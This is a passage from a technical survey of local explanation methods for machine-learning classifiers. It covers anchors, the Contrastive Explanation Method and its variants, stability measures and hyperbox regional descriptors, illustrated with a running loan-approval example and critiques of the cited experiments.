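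*Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (2021) tests anchors against a learned distribution instead of a uniform one. The classifier had to distinguish 3s from 5s in black-and-white images of handwritten digits. A separate model of how the images vary supplied plausible values for the pixels outside each anchor. The anchors were "quite overconfident", because the probability of keeping the class was well below the desired 0.95. In one set of comparisons it averaged 0.66. Unrealistic inputs are a less convincing explanation for the shortfall here, although the result depends on how well the separate model matches real handwriting.

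The paper's remedy is to use the learned distribution when choosing the pixels. Finding explanations of the same size as the anchors took 45 seconds on average, compared with 454 for the anchors, although the faster program used 16 parallel threads. The method needs a good model of the data, which can be hard to obtain, and was limited to binary features.

### Anchors that contradict each other

An auditor can detect some exceptions without access to the model. Suppose a rejected applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 40 receives the anchor "income is at most 60 and debt is at least 15", which has a precision of 0.988. A person with an income of 52 and a debt of 19 satisfies both this anchor, which predicts rejection, and the approved applicant's anchor, which predicts approval. Both anchors are valid, but one must be wrong about this person.

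Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, use the term negative overlap for two rules that predict different classes but can both apply to the same input. Their program uses a logic solver to check each pair of rules with different predictions for such an input. They reran the original anchor experiments on the adult, rcdv and lending data with four types of model, and found contradictory anchors in every case. The overlap was smallest for random forests and largest for logistic regression.

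Like anchors, rules from other methods can overlap while making different predictions. The same researchers found this in rule sets from two rule-learning programs, Orange and Boomer. On average, about half of the pairs of rules with different predictions overlapped for Orange, and 99% did for Boomer. Boomer combines many overlapping rules on purpose to improve accuracy, but a person who receives a single anchor has no other rules to compare it with.

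Siala and colleagues let users exclude impossible inputs by adding background knowledge, for example that an unemployed person cannot have a salary above $50,000. This reduces false alarms but may not remove the contradiction. For example, even if debts never exceed 30% of income, both loan rules still apply to someone with an income of 55 and a debt of 16. In the experiments, the automatically generated background knowledge ruled out only basic inconsistencies, such as a length that is both 17 and above 30. Some of the contradictions may therefore involve only inputs that never occur. Even a realistic contradiction does not show which rule is wrong, so the auditor still has to query the model.

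### Different rules for the same input

Running the search twice on the same input can produce two different anchors. Suppose the bank cuts both features at their deciles, so that income has a cut at every 10 and debt at every 5. The original applicant then satisfies both "income at least 50 and debt at most 20" and "income at least 60 and debt at most 25". Each rule has a precision of 0.975 and a coverage of 20%, and no other rule with these cuts does better. The search returns one of the two by chance, so the applicant may read either that debt can rise to 20 or that it can rise to 25.

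Amoukou and Brunel (2021), in *Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules*, measured this instability on random forests for three datasets: COMPAS, which concerns reoffending; NHANES I, a health survey; and a record of which employees left a company. For each of 100 test inputs, they made 50 copies with random noise too small to change the prediction, and counted the different rules they got. They did the same for their own method, which produces "sufficient rules". The table also shows, from a separate comparison on the same datasets, how often the rules were correct on unseen cases and what share of cases they covered.

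| | COMPAS | NHANES I | Employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different anchors per input | 10 | 6.83 | 14 |
| Different sufficient rules per input | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Correct, anchors | 92% | 96% | 95% |
| Correct, sufficient rules | 95% | 97% | 95% |
| Coverage, anchors | 23% | 31% | 74% |
| Coverage, sufficient rules | 30% | 41% | 76% |

On COMPAS, the anchor program returned an average of seven different rules even without any noise, so small changes to the input cannot be the only cause of the differing rules.

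The paper reports standard deviations in the number of anchors of 76 for COMPAS, 139 for NHANES I and 58 for the employee data. These are impossibly large, because 50 copies and the original can produce at most 51 different rules. The figures are probably variances, which would make the standard deviations about 9, 12 and 8. On NHANES I the standard deviation would still exceed the average, so many inputs probably had only a few different anchors while some had dozens, which makes an average of seven a poor guide to any one input.

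A count of different rules also does not measure how many are wrong, because two different anchors can both be valid, as the two loan anchors above are. The instability matters most when someone reads an anchor as the only reason for a decision, or when a bank has to give two similar applicants consistent explanations.

Amoukou and Brunel's method first finds a smallest set of features that, when held at their present values, keeps the prediction the same with high probability (they suggest 0.9). It then looks for the largest box of values for those features in which every point meets that probability, whereas an anchor has to meet its threshold only on average across the box. For the loan approval, no value of a single feature gives a probability above 0.8, so a sufficient rule must include both features and have no exceptions. The largest such box is the widest of the joint ranges in the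 first section, an income of at least 60 and a debt of at most 20.

In practice, the method has to estimate these probabilities with a random forest. Amoukou and Brunel proved that the estimates approach the true values as the data grows, but this does not guarantee that a particular rule is correct. They recommend the method mainly for data on which tree-based models work well. The models explained in their comparison were also random forests, which may have favoured the method.

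### Bin edges, rare classes and long rules

Cut points can make an anchor change when the prediction does not. If the applicant's income falls from 60 to 59.9, they no longer satisfy "income at least 60", and the search has to use another rule. The cuts also determine which rules qualify. With the debt cut at 23 instead of 20, the original loan rule would have a precision of 0.944 and would not be an anchor. The limit of 20 therefore depends partly on how the bank divided the feature.

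A condition such as "income at least 50" also has no upper limit. *CFIRE* (2025) points out that half-open intervals like this suggest that the model behaves the same however far the value moves. Suppose the bank's model rejected incomes above 200 as typing errors. If the sample contained no such incomes, the search would return the same anchor, and the rule would not show that they were never tested.

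One repair is to choose better cut points. According to Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau's *A Sea of Words*, Delaunay and colleagues replaced the usual quantiles with the smallest number of intervals needed to separate the classes. This helps when the class changes at a particular value of one feature. But the loan boundary is diagonal, so the limit on debt depends on income and no single cut separates approved from rejected applicants.

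Imbalanced data cause a different problem. Seldon's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the search takes its replacement values from the training set. If most records belong to one class, inputs from the rare class receive values typical of the common one, so the search has to fix many features before the prediction holds often enough. The loan example has a mild version of this. Rejection is more common than approval, and "income at most 40" alone reaches a precision of 0.95, while no single condition for approval exceeds 0.80.

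The bank could balance the sample so that half the records are approvals. The precision of the approval anchor would rise from 0.975 to about 0.988, but the precision of "income at most 40" as a rule for rejection would fall from 0.95 to about 0.90. The model's decisions would be the same, and neither new figure would describe the rule's precision among the bank's real applicants.

Inputs near the boundary also tend to need long rules, as the previous section showed. In Amoukou and Brunel's test on NHANES I, 704 of 991 anchors had a single condition, but 35 had eight or more and the longest had 16. No sufficient rule on the same data had more than seven conditions. Amoukou and Brunel attribute the long anchors to sampling that treats features as independent. Some may instead be long because the input is near the boundary, and in those cases a long rule fairly describes an unstable prediction.

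### How a necessary word can disappear

For text, the effect of the perturbation distribution is simple enough to calculate. Lopardo and colleagues analysed the default setting of the official anchor program, which has a 1/2 probability of replacing each word outside the rule with an unknown-word marker. When they examined the program in February 2023, it could also take replacement words from a language model, but it did not offer the 2018 paper's method of substituting similar words.

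Their proofs concern models that represent a text by how often each word occurs, with more weight for rare words. Such a model ignores the marker, so replacing a word has the same effect as deleting it. Suppose the model calls a review positive only if it contains both "very" and "good". For "Food is very good!", the anchor consists of these two words, as it should. Now suppose a review contains "good" once and "very" m times. If the rule fixes only "good", the prediction stays positive as long as at least one "very" survives, which has a probability of

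1 − (1/2)^m.

With four occurrences of "very", the precision of "good" alone is 0.9375, just below the threshold. With five it is 0.969, so "good" qualifies as an anchor, and the program drops "very" from the explanation because it prefers shorter rules. In 100 runs of the official program, the word usually dropped out when the researchers added the fifth occurrence. The model still requires "very" for a positive prediction, so a person who applied the anchor to "The food is good" would wrongly expect one. The precision of 0.969 is correct for damaged copies of one repetitive review, but it is weak evidence about other reviews.

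The results for linear models are more reassuring. Each word's influence is its coefficient multiplied by a weight for its rarity. Lopardo and colleagues showed that an exhaustive search adds the words with the largest positive influence first and continues until the rule is precise enough. They compared this prediction with real anchors for three sets of reviews. They measured overlap as the number of words in both the anchor and the predicted list, divided by the number in either.

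| Predictions included | Restaurants | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| All positive predictions | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Probability below 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| Probability below 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.59 |

The match is worse for confident predictions because many short rules pass the threshold and the program chooses among them at random. Anchors can therefore vary most for the most stable predictions. An exhaustive search would reduce this randomness, although ties would remain. It would also leave out words that the model ignores, which the real program sometimes includes because it estimates precision from samples. However, long texts have too many possible rules for an exhaustive search to be practical.

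Neural networks behaved similarly when Lopardo and colleagues replaced the coefficient with the slope of the output with respect to each word. The average match was between 0.45 and 0.76 for all positive predictions and reached 0.88 for some groups of less confident ones. They suggest that users could list the words with the largest weighted slopes directly, which is faster and avoids the random search. This requires access to the network's slopes, so it does not work on a black box.

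Text anchors also list only words that are present, so they cannot express that "good" makes a review positive only when "not" is missing. Delaunay and colleagues extended anchors to include absent words, which makes the rules more expressive but adds many more conditions to search.

### Stricter thresholds

The simplest response to exceptions is to raise the threshold τ. At 0.99, the loan rule no longer qualifies because its precision is 0.975. With cuts at the deciles, the best remaining rule requires an income of at least 60 and a debt of at most 20, which reduces coverage from 20% to 16%. *ReasonX* (2026) also found that, on average over 100 test inputs, anchors became less general as the required confidence rose. Raising the threshold does not change the perturbation distribution, so a rule with a precision of 0.99 for last year's applicants may still do badly for next year's.

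ReasonX derives rules from a decision tree that imitates the original model. In the same tests, its rules were longer than anchors but had higher precision and coverage on average, and it was roughly 10 to 100 times faster. Unlike anchors, its rules covered more cases as the required confidence rose. But ReasonX returns no rule when the tree cannot classify an input with enough confidence, which may remove some of the hardest cases from its averages, while the anchor program always returned a rule. ReasonX's rules can also be wrong wherever the tree and the original model disagree.

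## How CEM finds what must be present and what must be absent

The Contrastive Explanation Method (CEM) solves two optimisation problems for each input, one to find what must be present and one to find what must be absent. The search for an anchor instead relies on sampling, filling in the features outside the rule with values from other people's records. Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018) introduced CEM in *Explanations based on the Missing* and took its two central terms from medicine and criminology.

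The example in the CEM paper is a patient with a cough, a cold and a fever but no sputum or chills. A doctor would probably diagnose flu rather than pneumonia. The cough, cold and fever are pertinent positives, because their presence supports the diagnosis. Sputum and chills are pertinent negatives, because they would point to pneumonia and so must be absent. In CEM, a pertinent positive is a minimal part of the input that yields the original class on its own, and a pertinent negative is a minimal addition that would change the class.

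A cough, a cold and a fever are also compatible with pneumonia, as the researchers acknowledge, so they are enough for a diagnosis of flu only if other symptoms are absent. For a computer model, someone has to choose a baseline value for each feature that counts as "absent". The natural baseline in a picture of a white digit on a black background is a black pixel, but income and debt have no obvious baseline.

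### The two objectives

Write x for the input, δ for the change, c for the predicted class, and s_c and s_j for the model's scores for that class and a rival j. To find a pertinent negative, CEM minimises

λ·L⁻(δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖x + δ − AE(x + δ)‖₂²,

where δ may only add to the input. The four terms have different purposes:

- **Class loss.** L⁻(δ) is the larger of −κ and s_c(x + δ) − max s_j(x + δ), where the maximum is over the rivals. It is positive while the original class leads, and stops falling once a rival leads by κ, the confidence margin. The weight λ determines how much this term counts.
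- **Sparsity penalty.** The sum of the absolute changes, weighted by β, encourages the solver to leave most features alone.
- **Size penalty.** The sum of the squared changes discourages a large change to any one feature.
- **Autoencoder term.** An autoencoder, AE, is a network that compresses an input and then rebuilds it. It rebuilds familiar inputs well and strange ones badly, so a large difference suggests that the changed input is unrealistic. Users set γ to zero if they have no good autoencoder.

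For a pertinent positive, δ is the part of the input that remains, and the model classifies δ alone:

λ·L⁺(δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖δ − AE(δ)‖₂².

L⁺(δ) is the larger of −κ and max s_j(δ) − s_c(δ), so it falls as the original class gains on its rivals.

In the loan example, the loan score can serve as the approval score and a constant 20 as the rejection score. With κ = 0, both searches stop at the decision boundary. With κ = 5, a pertinent negative needs a loan score of 15 and a pertinent positive a loan score of 25.

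A pertinent negative is an adversarial example made only by adding to the input. Its distance from the input is therefore an upper limit on the robustness radius. This limit is often loose, because the nearest boundary may lie in a direction that involves removing something. *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary* (2020) also points out that CEM's pertinent negatives do not lie on the boundary.

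### The solver

The sparsity penalty has a sharp corner at zero, where it has no slope, so ordinary gradient descent rarely leaves a feature exactly unchanged. CEM uses projected FISTA, a fast iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm that handles this penalty separately. If g is the rest of the objective and α_k is the step size, each iteration computes

δ_{k+1} = Π[ S_β( y_k − α_k ∇g(y_k) ) ],

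y_{k+1} = Π[ δ_{k+1} + k/(k + 3) × (δ_{k+1} − δ_k) ].

In words:

1. Starting from y_k, the solver takes a step in the direction that lowers g fastest.
2. The function S_β moves every entry closer to zero by β, and sets any entry that is already within β of zero to exactly zero.
3. The projection Π replaces any forbidden value with the nearest permitted one.
4. The second formula continues a little further in the same direction, which speeds up the search.

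The loan applicant has an income of 60 and a debt of 10. Suppose λ is 100, the step size is 0.01 and β is 0.1. The first downhill step lowers income by 1 and raises debt by 2, and shrinkage reduces these changes to 0.9 and 1.9. With a baseline of zero, a fall in income counts as a removal, so the projection resets that change to zero, leaving only the 1.9 increase in debt.

The solver also has to find a suitable λ. If λ is too small, leaving the class unchanged gives a lower loss than making the necessary change. In the 2018 experiments, the program ran nine searches of 1,000 iterations each, starting with a λ of 0.1. If a search failed to change the class, the next one used a λ ten times as large. Otherwise, the program chose the next value by averaging. It kept the smallest successful change.

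With β = 0.1, the objective for the loan applicant is lowest at 0.05 of extra debt when λ is 0.1, 0.95 when λ is 1 and 9.95 when λ is 10. The boundary is 10 away, so all three fall short, and the search first reaches it when λ is 100. For a neural network, the objective can have many local minima, and the solver may stop at one that is not the lowest. The "smallest" part or addition is then only the smallest the solver found.

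### The loan applicant with a baseline of zero

If zero means "nothing present" for both features, the applicant's pertinent positive is an income of 20 and no debt. This is the smallest part of the application that the bank would still approve. The pertinent negative is just over 10 of extra debt, which brings the total debt to just over 20.

If the applicant's income fell to 20 while their debt stayed at 10, the score would be 0 and the bank would reject them. The pertinent positive keeps the approval at an income of 20 only because it also removes the debt, so it doesn't show that the applicant's income could fall that far. Everyone the bank approves has the same pertinent positive, because they all have an income of at least 20.

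The pertinent negative is more useful because it gives the correct debt limit when income stays at 60. But the applicant would also lose approval if their income fell below 40, and CEM cannot report this because a fall in income is not an addition. Someone who expects to work fewer hours next year would not learn about that risk from either result.

### Choosing a different baseline

Dhurandhar, Pedapati and colleagues (2019) agreed in *Model Agnostic Contrastive Explanations for Structured Data* that zero is often an unrealistic baseline for tabular data. Their version, MACEM, ideally takes the baseline values from the user. Otherwise it uses the median of each numerical feature and the most common value of each categorical one, because they considered ordinary values the least informative. They also redefined a pertinent positive as a sparse example of the same class whose features are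 no farther from the baseline than the input's. A pertinent negative became the closest example of another class whose features are at least as far from the baseline as the input's.

The loan medians are an income of 50 and a debt of 25, which together score 0. Each extra thousand of income adds one point, and each thousand less of debt adds two. Without a sparsity penalty, the solver reaches a score of 20 with an income of 54 and a debt of 17. If the penalty weight β is at least 20 and the bank measures both features in thousands, the solver changes only the debt. The pertinent positive is then "debt 10 below baseline", meaning an income of 50 and a debt of 15. The β of 0.1 from the 2018 experiments, which were not about loans, would barely change the result obtained without a penalty.

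This pertinent positive does show a range of changes that would keep the approval. It has the lowest income and highest debt in one of the joint ranges from the first section, so the bank also approves anyone who earns at least as much and owes no more. We could not infer this if the model sometimes penalised higher incomes, because CEM checks only one point and not the region around it.

The new baseline makes the pertinent negative worse. Raising the applicant's debt from 10 to just over 20 no longer counts as an addition, because it brings the debt closer to the median of 25. Raising income or lowering debt does count, but only makes approval more secure. Because the definition uses absolute distances, it also allows a change that crosses the baseline. An income just under 40 is slightly farther from the baseline of 50 than the present 60, and it leads to rejection. The pertinent negative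 is therefore a fall in income of just over 20, although a rise in debt of half that size would be enough to cause rejection. A solver that moves in small steps might not find it, because all incomes between 40 and 60 are forbidden.

Changing the baseline switches the reported danger from debt to income, even though the model and the applicant stay the same. Anyone who gives a person a CEM explanation therefore needs to include the baseline.

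### Digits, invoices and brain scans

The 2018 paper tested CEM on three datasets, the first of which was MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The researchers trained a network on 60,000 images, and it classified 99.4% of the test images correctly. For one image of a 3, the pertinent positive was a set of pixels that itself looks like a 3, and the pertinent negative was a short horizontal line at the top that would turn the digit into a 5. Other additions turned a 4 and a 7 into 9s, and a 0 into an 8.

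The autoencoder made both pertinent positives and pertinent negatives larger. For one image of a 2, a small part of the tail was enough for the network to recognise the digit when CEM ran without the autoencoder, but the pertinent positive found with it had a thicker tail and included more of the vertical curve. Dhurandhar and colleagues found the larger versions easier to interpret, though the smaller one is better evidence of how little the network needs. They compared CEM with other explanation methods by looking at example images, so the comparison does not measure how often CEM did better.

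The second dataset contained a year of invoices from a large corporation, which a team of approvers had labelled as low, medium or high risk. Most of the features were warning signs, such as a vendor in a high-risk country, or reassurances, such as a vendor registered with the company. These suit CEM well because each is either present or absent. A three-layer network predicted the labels with 91.6% accuracy.

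Experts then examined 45 invoices, 15 from each class, and judged whether the features in each explanation were suitable to produce the classification. They accepted 90.3% of CEM's pertinent positives and 94.7% of its pertinent negatives. They also judged the features that counted in favour of the class according to LIME and to layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces a network's output back to its inputs, and accepted 86.6% for LIME and 88.2% for LRP. CEM's lead over these two methods on pertinent positives amounts to one or two invoices out of 45, which is too few to rank the methods.

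One medium-risk invoice came from a registered vendor in a high-risk country, for a type of goods often open to fraud. Its pertinent positive was the vendor's registration together with the risky goods. Its pertinent negative was the vendor's appearance on a government list of forbidden parties, which an expert said would certainly get the invoice blocked. A medium-risk invoice could also have moved towards low risk, but the solver found a smaller change towards high risk. The expert's comment supports the explanation as a sensible account of fraud, but it is weaker evidence about the network, which may use the features in ways an expert would not.

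The third experiment used brain scans of 147 people with autism and 146 without. Each scan gave a table of correlations between the activity of 200 brain regions. A single-layer network distinguished the two groups with 61% accuracy, similar to other methods at the time but not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers chose ten people, five from each predicted class. In four of the five classified as autistic, the pertinent positives mostly involved the visual network. In all five, the pertinent negatives mostly involved the default mode network, a set of regions most active at rest. The pattern was reversed in the five classified as typical.

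Dhurandhar and colleagues consider these results consistent with earlier findings about autism. LRP associated the visual network with only two of the five autistic classifications, and they take this to suggest that CEM is more reliable. But each group had only five people, and the classifier is wrong about four times in ten, which makes it a poor source of evidence about the brain.

The team also passed every result back through the classifier. On all three datasets, every pertinent positive kept the original class and every pertinent negative changed it. This is to be expected, because the solver selects its answer from candidates that have already passed this test. The paper doesn't report how often the solver found no candidate, which would be more informative.

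### Tables, categories and decision trees

The original solver needs the slope of the model's output, so it does not work on a black box. MACEM estimates the slope from queries by comparing the model's score at the current point with its score a short distance away in a random direction, and averaging over many directions. In the 2019 experiments, it used 50 directions per step and 100 steps, so one search took at least 5,000 queries.

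Categorical features are harder because their values have no natural order. MACEM's practical solution is to order them by frequency. If a value occurs n times and the most common value occurs m times, it is placed at

(m − n)/(m − 1)

on a scale from 0 to 1. If A occurs 11 times, B 6 times and C once, they are at 0, 0.5 and 1. The solver moves along this scale and rounds to the nearest category before each query. This is efficient, but it treats a rare category as a larger "addition" than a common one, whatever the two mean. Two categories with the same frequency also end up at the same point, where the scale cannot separate them.

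The alternative gives each category its own probability and averages the model's output over categories drawn at random. Dhurandhar and colleagues consider this method better grounded in theory, but it needs many more model queries, so they used the frequency scale in their experiments.

CEM also has difficulty with decision trees. A tree's output is constant over a range of values and then jumps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere. Seldon says that users of its Alibi library who apply CEM to tree-based models find no examples of another class for this reason, and it recommends a different method. MACEM may avoid the problem if its random steps are long enough to cross a jump, but if the output is constant over a wider range, its estimate of the slope is also zero. The paper's bound on the error of this estimate assumes a smooth model, which a tree is not.

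The 2019 paper tested MACEM on single trees and forests of 100 trees, using five datasets that covered loans, astronomy, spinal conditions and smells. It reports that every pertinent positive kept the class and every pertinent negative changed it. For one rejected German loan application, the pertinent positive was that the bank would still have rejected the applicant even if they had not needed a co-applicant and had had less credit card debt. The pertinent negative was that the bank would have approved the applicant if they had had more money in their current account, a lower instalment rate and no dependants.

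Two experts, one in finance and one in neuroscience, each judged 50 randomly chosen explanations without knowing which method had produced them. The table shows how many they considered reasonable.

| Data and model | Positives, MACEM | Positives, LIME | Negatives, MACEM | Negatives, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, tree | 41 | 34 | 39 | 15 |
| Loans, forest | 44 | 27 | 38 | 19 |
| Smells, tree | 43 | 34 | 40 | 18 |
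| Smells, forest | 41 | 32 | 39 | 20 |

The gap for pertinent negatives is large partly because CEM was compared with a weak alternative. LIME does not produce pertinent negatives, so the researchers constructed substitutes by setting every feature that supported the class to its baseline value. These substitutes changed the class in only 9% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset and model. The gap for pertinent positives is smaller but consistent, although it depends on one person's judgement in each field.

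In both datasets, MACEM's pertinent positives tended to contain the features near the top of the decision tree, and its pertinent negatives the features lower down. Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest that many inputs of a class share the same pertinent positive, while a pertinent negative depends much more on the individual input. The loan model is an extreme case, because all approved applicants share one pertinent positive when the baseline is zero.

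### Photographs and language models

In a colour photograph, no single colour means "nothing present". Brightening a dark object could make it disappear into a bright background, yet CEM would count this as an addition. *Generating Contrastive Explanations with Monotonic Attribute Functions* (Luss, Chen and colleagues, 2019) therefore defines additions in terms of concepts. Its method, CEM-MAF, uses a separate function for each concept, such as makeup or a fringe, with higher values when the concept is present. A pertinent negative should raise as few of these functions as possible and lower none. A generative model creates the new picture to keep it realistic.

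Luss and colleagues applied CEM-MAF to a network that classified celebrity photographs by age, sex and whether the person was smiling. In one case, adding brown hair, makeup and a fringe changed "young, male, smiling" to "old, female, smiling". In another, the change from female to male removed a fringe, which breaks the rule against removals. They explain that the objective penalises removals but does not forbid them. *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary* adds that choosing the weights for the different penalties requires elaborate experiments that need a lot of computation.

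To find pertinent positives, CEM-MAF divides a photograph into 200 patches, ranks them and adds them one by one until the network returns the original class. It used 16 patches on average for the celebrity photographs, while LIME selected 75. LIME's patches gave the original class only 30% of the time. CEM-MAF's success rate was 100% because it keeps adding patches until the network returns that class.

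A pertinent positive can depend heavily on the blank background, as in images of skin lesions. For ordinary moles, one patch out of 200 was enough to keep the classification. Luss and colleagues attribute this to the large share of moles in the data. The network presumably defaults to "mole" when it has little other information, so the single patch probably reflects this default more than the lesion.

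A language model that writes text has no predicted class to keep or change, so *CELL your Model* (Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar, 2024) replaces the class with a scoring function that compares the original response with the response to an edited prompt. The score could measure, for example, how strongly the second response contradicts the first. The method searches for the edited prompt with the fewest replacements whose score reaches a chosen threshold. In one example, a model answered a question about right-wing conservatism by describing political trends as complex. When the question was only about conservatism, the model gave the opposite answer.

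The simpler of the two algorithms masks each word or group of words in turn, has another model fill the gap, and keeps the replacement with the highest score. It then repeats this on the rest of the prompt. Replacing single words could take up to 210 queries for a 20-word prompt and up to 80,200 for a 400-word document. The second algorithm, CELL, therefore sets a fixed limit on queries and divides them between new edits of the original prompt and further edits of the most promising versions.

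Luss and colleagues tested CELL on 500 prompts about moral questions and 500 news documents, using two versions of Llama 3.1. They compared it with asking a language model directly for a minimal edit that would produce a contradictory response. They report that a judging model rated CELL's prompts better and that CELL produced far more contradictions. A classifier of textual contradictions judged the responses, which may have given CELL an advantage because its own search used the same kind of classifier to score them.

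CELL has no equivalent of a pertinent positive, so it shows only what would change the response. It also replaces words instead of only adding them. If it finds no change that alters the response within its budget, the response may be stable or the search may have been too short.

### When the missing features return

A pertinent positive is sufficient when every other feature is at its baseline. In the real input, those features have their own values, and restoring only some of them can change the class. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, measure how often this happens. They start with a set K of features that an explanation method has selected, hide the rest, and restore a random set R of up to r hidden features. The soft stability rate is

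Pr[ f(K and R) = f(K) ],

where every possible set R is equally likely. If the rate is exactly 1, no such addition changes the prediction, which the researchers call hard stability.

In one example, a network recognised a loggerhead sea turtle both in a complete photograph and from only the parts that LIME had selected. When the researchers restored three more patches to those parts, the prediction changed to "coral reef".

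The applicant's pertinent positive has the same weakness. With a baseline of zero, it is an income of 20 with no debt. Restoring the income to 60 keeps the approval, but restoring only the debt of 10 leads to rejection. If r is 1, we can restore nothing, the income or the debt, and the approval holds in two of these three cases, so the rate is 2/3. If r is 2, we can also restore both, and the rate rises to 3/4. The rate is below 1 because the zero baseline removes the debt, which counts against approval. With the median baseline and strong sparsity, the pertinent positive is an income of 50 and a debt of 15, and the rate is 1 because restoring either feature raises the score.

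An auditor can estimate the rate for a black box by sampling. With 150 samples, the estimate is within 0.1 of the true rate with at least 90% confidence. The paper also describes a sampling test for hard stability, which requires the class to stay the same in every sample and needs only 22 samples at the same settings. But passing this test shows only, with at least 90% confidence, that no more than 10% of additions change the class, which is much weaker than true hard stability.

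Jin and colleagues calculated the rate for 2,000 ImageNet photographs and 10,653 tweets. They divided each photograph into 196 patches and kept the quarter that an explanation method ranked highest. On the image classifiers, LIME and SHAP, which also scores each feature's contribution, had higher rates than two methods based on slopes. All four did better than a random selection of patches. On RoBERTa, a language model, the differences between the methods were less clear.

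The figures depend on how the samples are drawn. Large sets outnumber small ones, so with 147 hidden patches and r = 3, about 98% of draws restore exactly three patches. A single patch that always changed the class would appear in only about 2% of draws, so the rate could still be 0.98. The researchers mention a stricter version that takes the lowest rate over all sizes up to r, but it would still average over which patches are restored.

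An older certificate by Xue and colleagues covers all additions without sampling them, but only for a smoothed classifier, which averages predictions over copies of the input with randomly hidden features. If each feature has a one in four chance of staying visible, the guarantee covers at most two restored features, and the classifier becomes less accurate. Jin and colleagues found that milder smoothing, with at least half the features visible on average, generally raised the soft stability rate with little loss of accuracy.

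The tests did not include CEM. Its pertinent positives may well be less stable than the selections tested, because the solver shrinks them until they only just keep the class. A larger κ would leave some margin but would also make the pertinent positive larger.

A high soft stability rate also doesn't mean an explanation is a precise anchor. Suppose an explanation keeps the applicant's income of 60 and hides the debt, which has a baseline of zero. The bank approves the application whether the debt is zero or its actual value of 10, so the soft stability rate is 1. But when the debt varies across the whole population, the bank approves only 40% of applications with an income of 60. Soft stability tests only the baseline and actual value of each hidden feature, whereas an anchor has to hold for other people's values too.

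### Which explanation is more likely to exist

Dhurandhar and colleagues argued in 2018 that CEM has an advantage over anchors because a dataset may contain no anchors, while "one can almost always find PPs and PNs" (pertinent positives and negatives). They described anchors as global rules and their own results as customised for each input. This overstates the difference, because the search for an anchor also starts from a particular input, which must satisfy the rule.

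The claim about existence depends on the settings of both methods. An input has no anchor only when the cut points are too coarse. If the bank cuts income and debt only at their medians, 75% of applicants have no anchor at the 0.95 threshold, compared with 1% if it cuts at the deciles.

A pertinent positive always exists when κ is zero, because the whole input is sufficient for its own class, but it can be trivial. With a baseline of zero, an empty loan application scores 0 and the bank rejects it, so every rejected applicant has an empty pertinent positive. A pertinent negative may not exist. If an applicant's debt is above 40, even the maximum income of 100 is not enough for approval, and a pertinent negative can't reduce the debt because it can only add to the input. This is the case for 20% of all applicants.

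The following applicants show how either method can fail when the other works, with cuts at the deciles for anchors and a baseline of zero for CEM:

| Applicant | Decision | A valid anchor | Pertinent positive | Pertinent negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| income 60, debt 10 | approved | income at least 50, debt at most 20 | income 20, no debt | over 10 more debt |
| income 25, debt 1 | approved | none (highest precision 0.9375) | income 20, no debt | over 1.5 more debt |
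| income 30, debt 45 | rejected | debt at least 40 | empty | none |

The second applicant supports the claim of Dhurandhar and colleagues, and the third contradicts it. The claim may be closer to the truth on images, where thousands of pixels offer many possible additions. But neither the 2018 paper nor the 2019 paper on tables counts the inputs for which the search failed or runs the anchor program on the same data. The 2019 paper suggests that pertinent negatives are harder to find than pertinent positives. When an input is deep inside its decision region, most of the solver's early steps leave the class unchanged, so the solver has fewer candidates to choose from.

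## Finding ranges of feature values that keep the decision

A hyperbox is a region with one interval for each numerical feature, such as an income from 50 to 100, and one set of allowed values for each categorical feature, such as "rents or owns a home". If the model predicts the same class everywhere inside the box, any combination of values within the limits keeps the decision, so the loan applicant's income and debt can safely change together. Pertinent positives and anchors don't provide such limits, because a pertinent positive is a single point and an anchor allows exceptions.

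### The largest box around an input

Dandl, Casalicchio and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Regional Descriptors*, look for the largest hyperbox B that contains the input x and has no exceptions:

maximise coverage(B) subject to precision(B) = 1 and x ∈ B.

Coverage is defined as it is for anchors, but precision is the share of predictions that are acceptable rather than the share in the original class. The user decides which predictions are acceptable, which could be the original class for a classifier or a range of probabilities for a model that outputs a probability. The researchers adapted the task from the search for anchors by raising the required precision to 1.

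The main example is a woman who applies for a €4,000 loan to buy a car. The model rates her as a moderate risk, which could mean a default probability between 30% and 60%, and the bank rejects her application. The table shows how far six of her nine features can vary without changing the rating, first one at a time and then all together.

| Feature | Customer | Allowed if nothing else changes | Allowed if everything can change |
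|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 22 | 19 to 75 | 19 to 22 |
| Job | skilled | any | skilled or highly skilled |
| Housing | rents | any | rents |
| Current account balance | moderate | little or moderate | little or moderate |
| Credit amount (€) | 4,000 | 2,127 to 8,424 | 4,000 to 5,389 |
| Duration (months) | 30 | 6 to 44 | 26 to 33 |

The other three features, sex, savings and the purpose of the credit, can take any value in both columns. The joint range for the credit amount is less than a quarter as wide as the separate one, and it does not allow a smaller credit. The customer will also leave the box on her next birthday, although a change of age alone would not affect her rating. A customer who leaves the box may therefore keep the same rating, but the box no longer guarantees it.

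Each point in the box supports a semi-factual, an "even if" statement about a change that would leave the decision the same. The bank could tell this customer that she would still be a moderate risk even if she had moderate savings and became highly skilled. This explains why she isn't a low risk, but it will convince her only if she already believes that savings and skills reduce risk. The box also covers changes for the worse. She would not become a high risk even if her current account balance fell from moderate to little. Many earlier methods returned one semi-factual at a time, whereas a box summarises a large number.

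Dandl and colleagues also use boxes to check which features matter. They proved that a feature the model ignores keeps its full range in any maximal box (one that cannot grow in any direction without including an exception). They also proved that a feature that affects the prediction locally has a restricted range in any box with a precision of 1. A box that excludes men could therefore be a sign that the model treats men and women differently, though the researchers point out that a box that includes both does not show that the model is fair.

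### Largest is not always most useful

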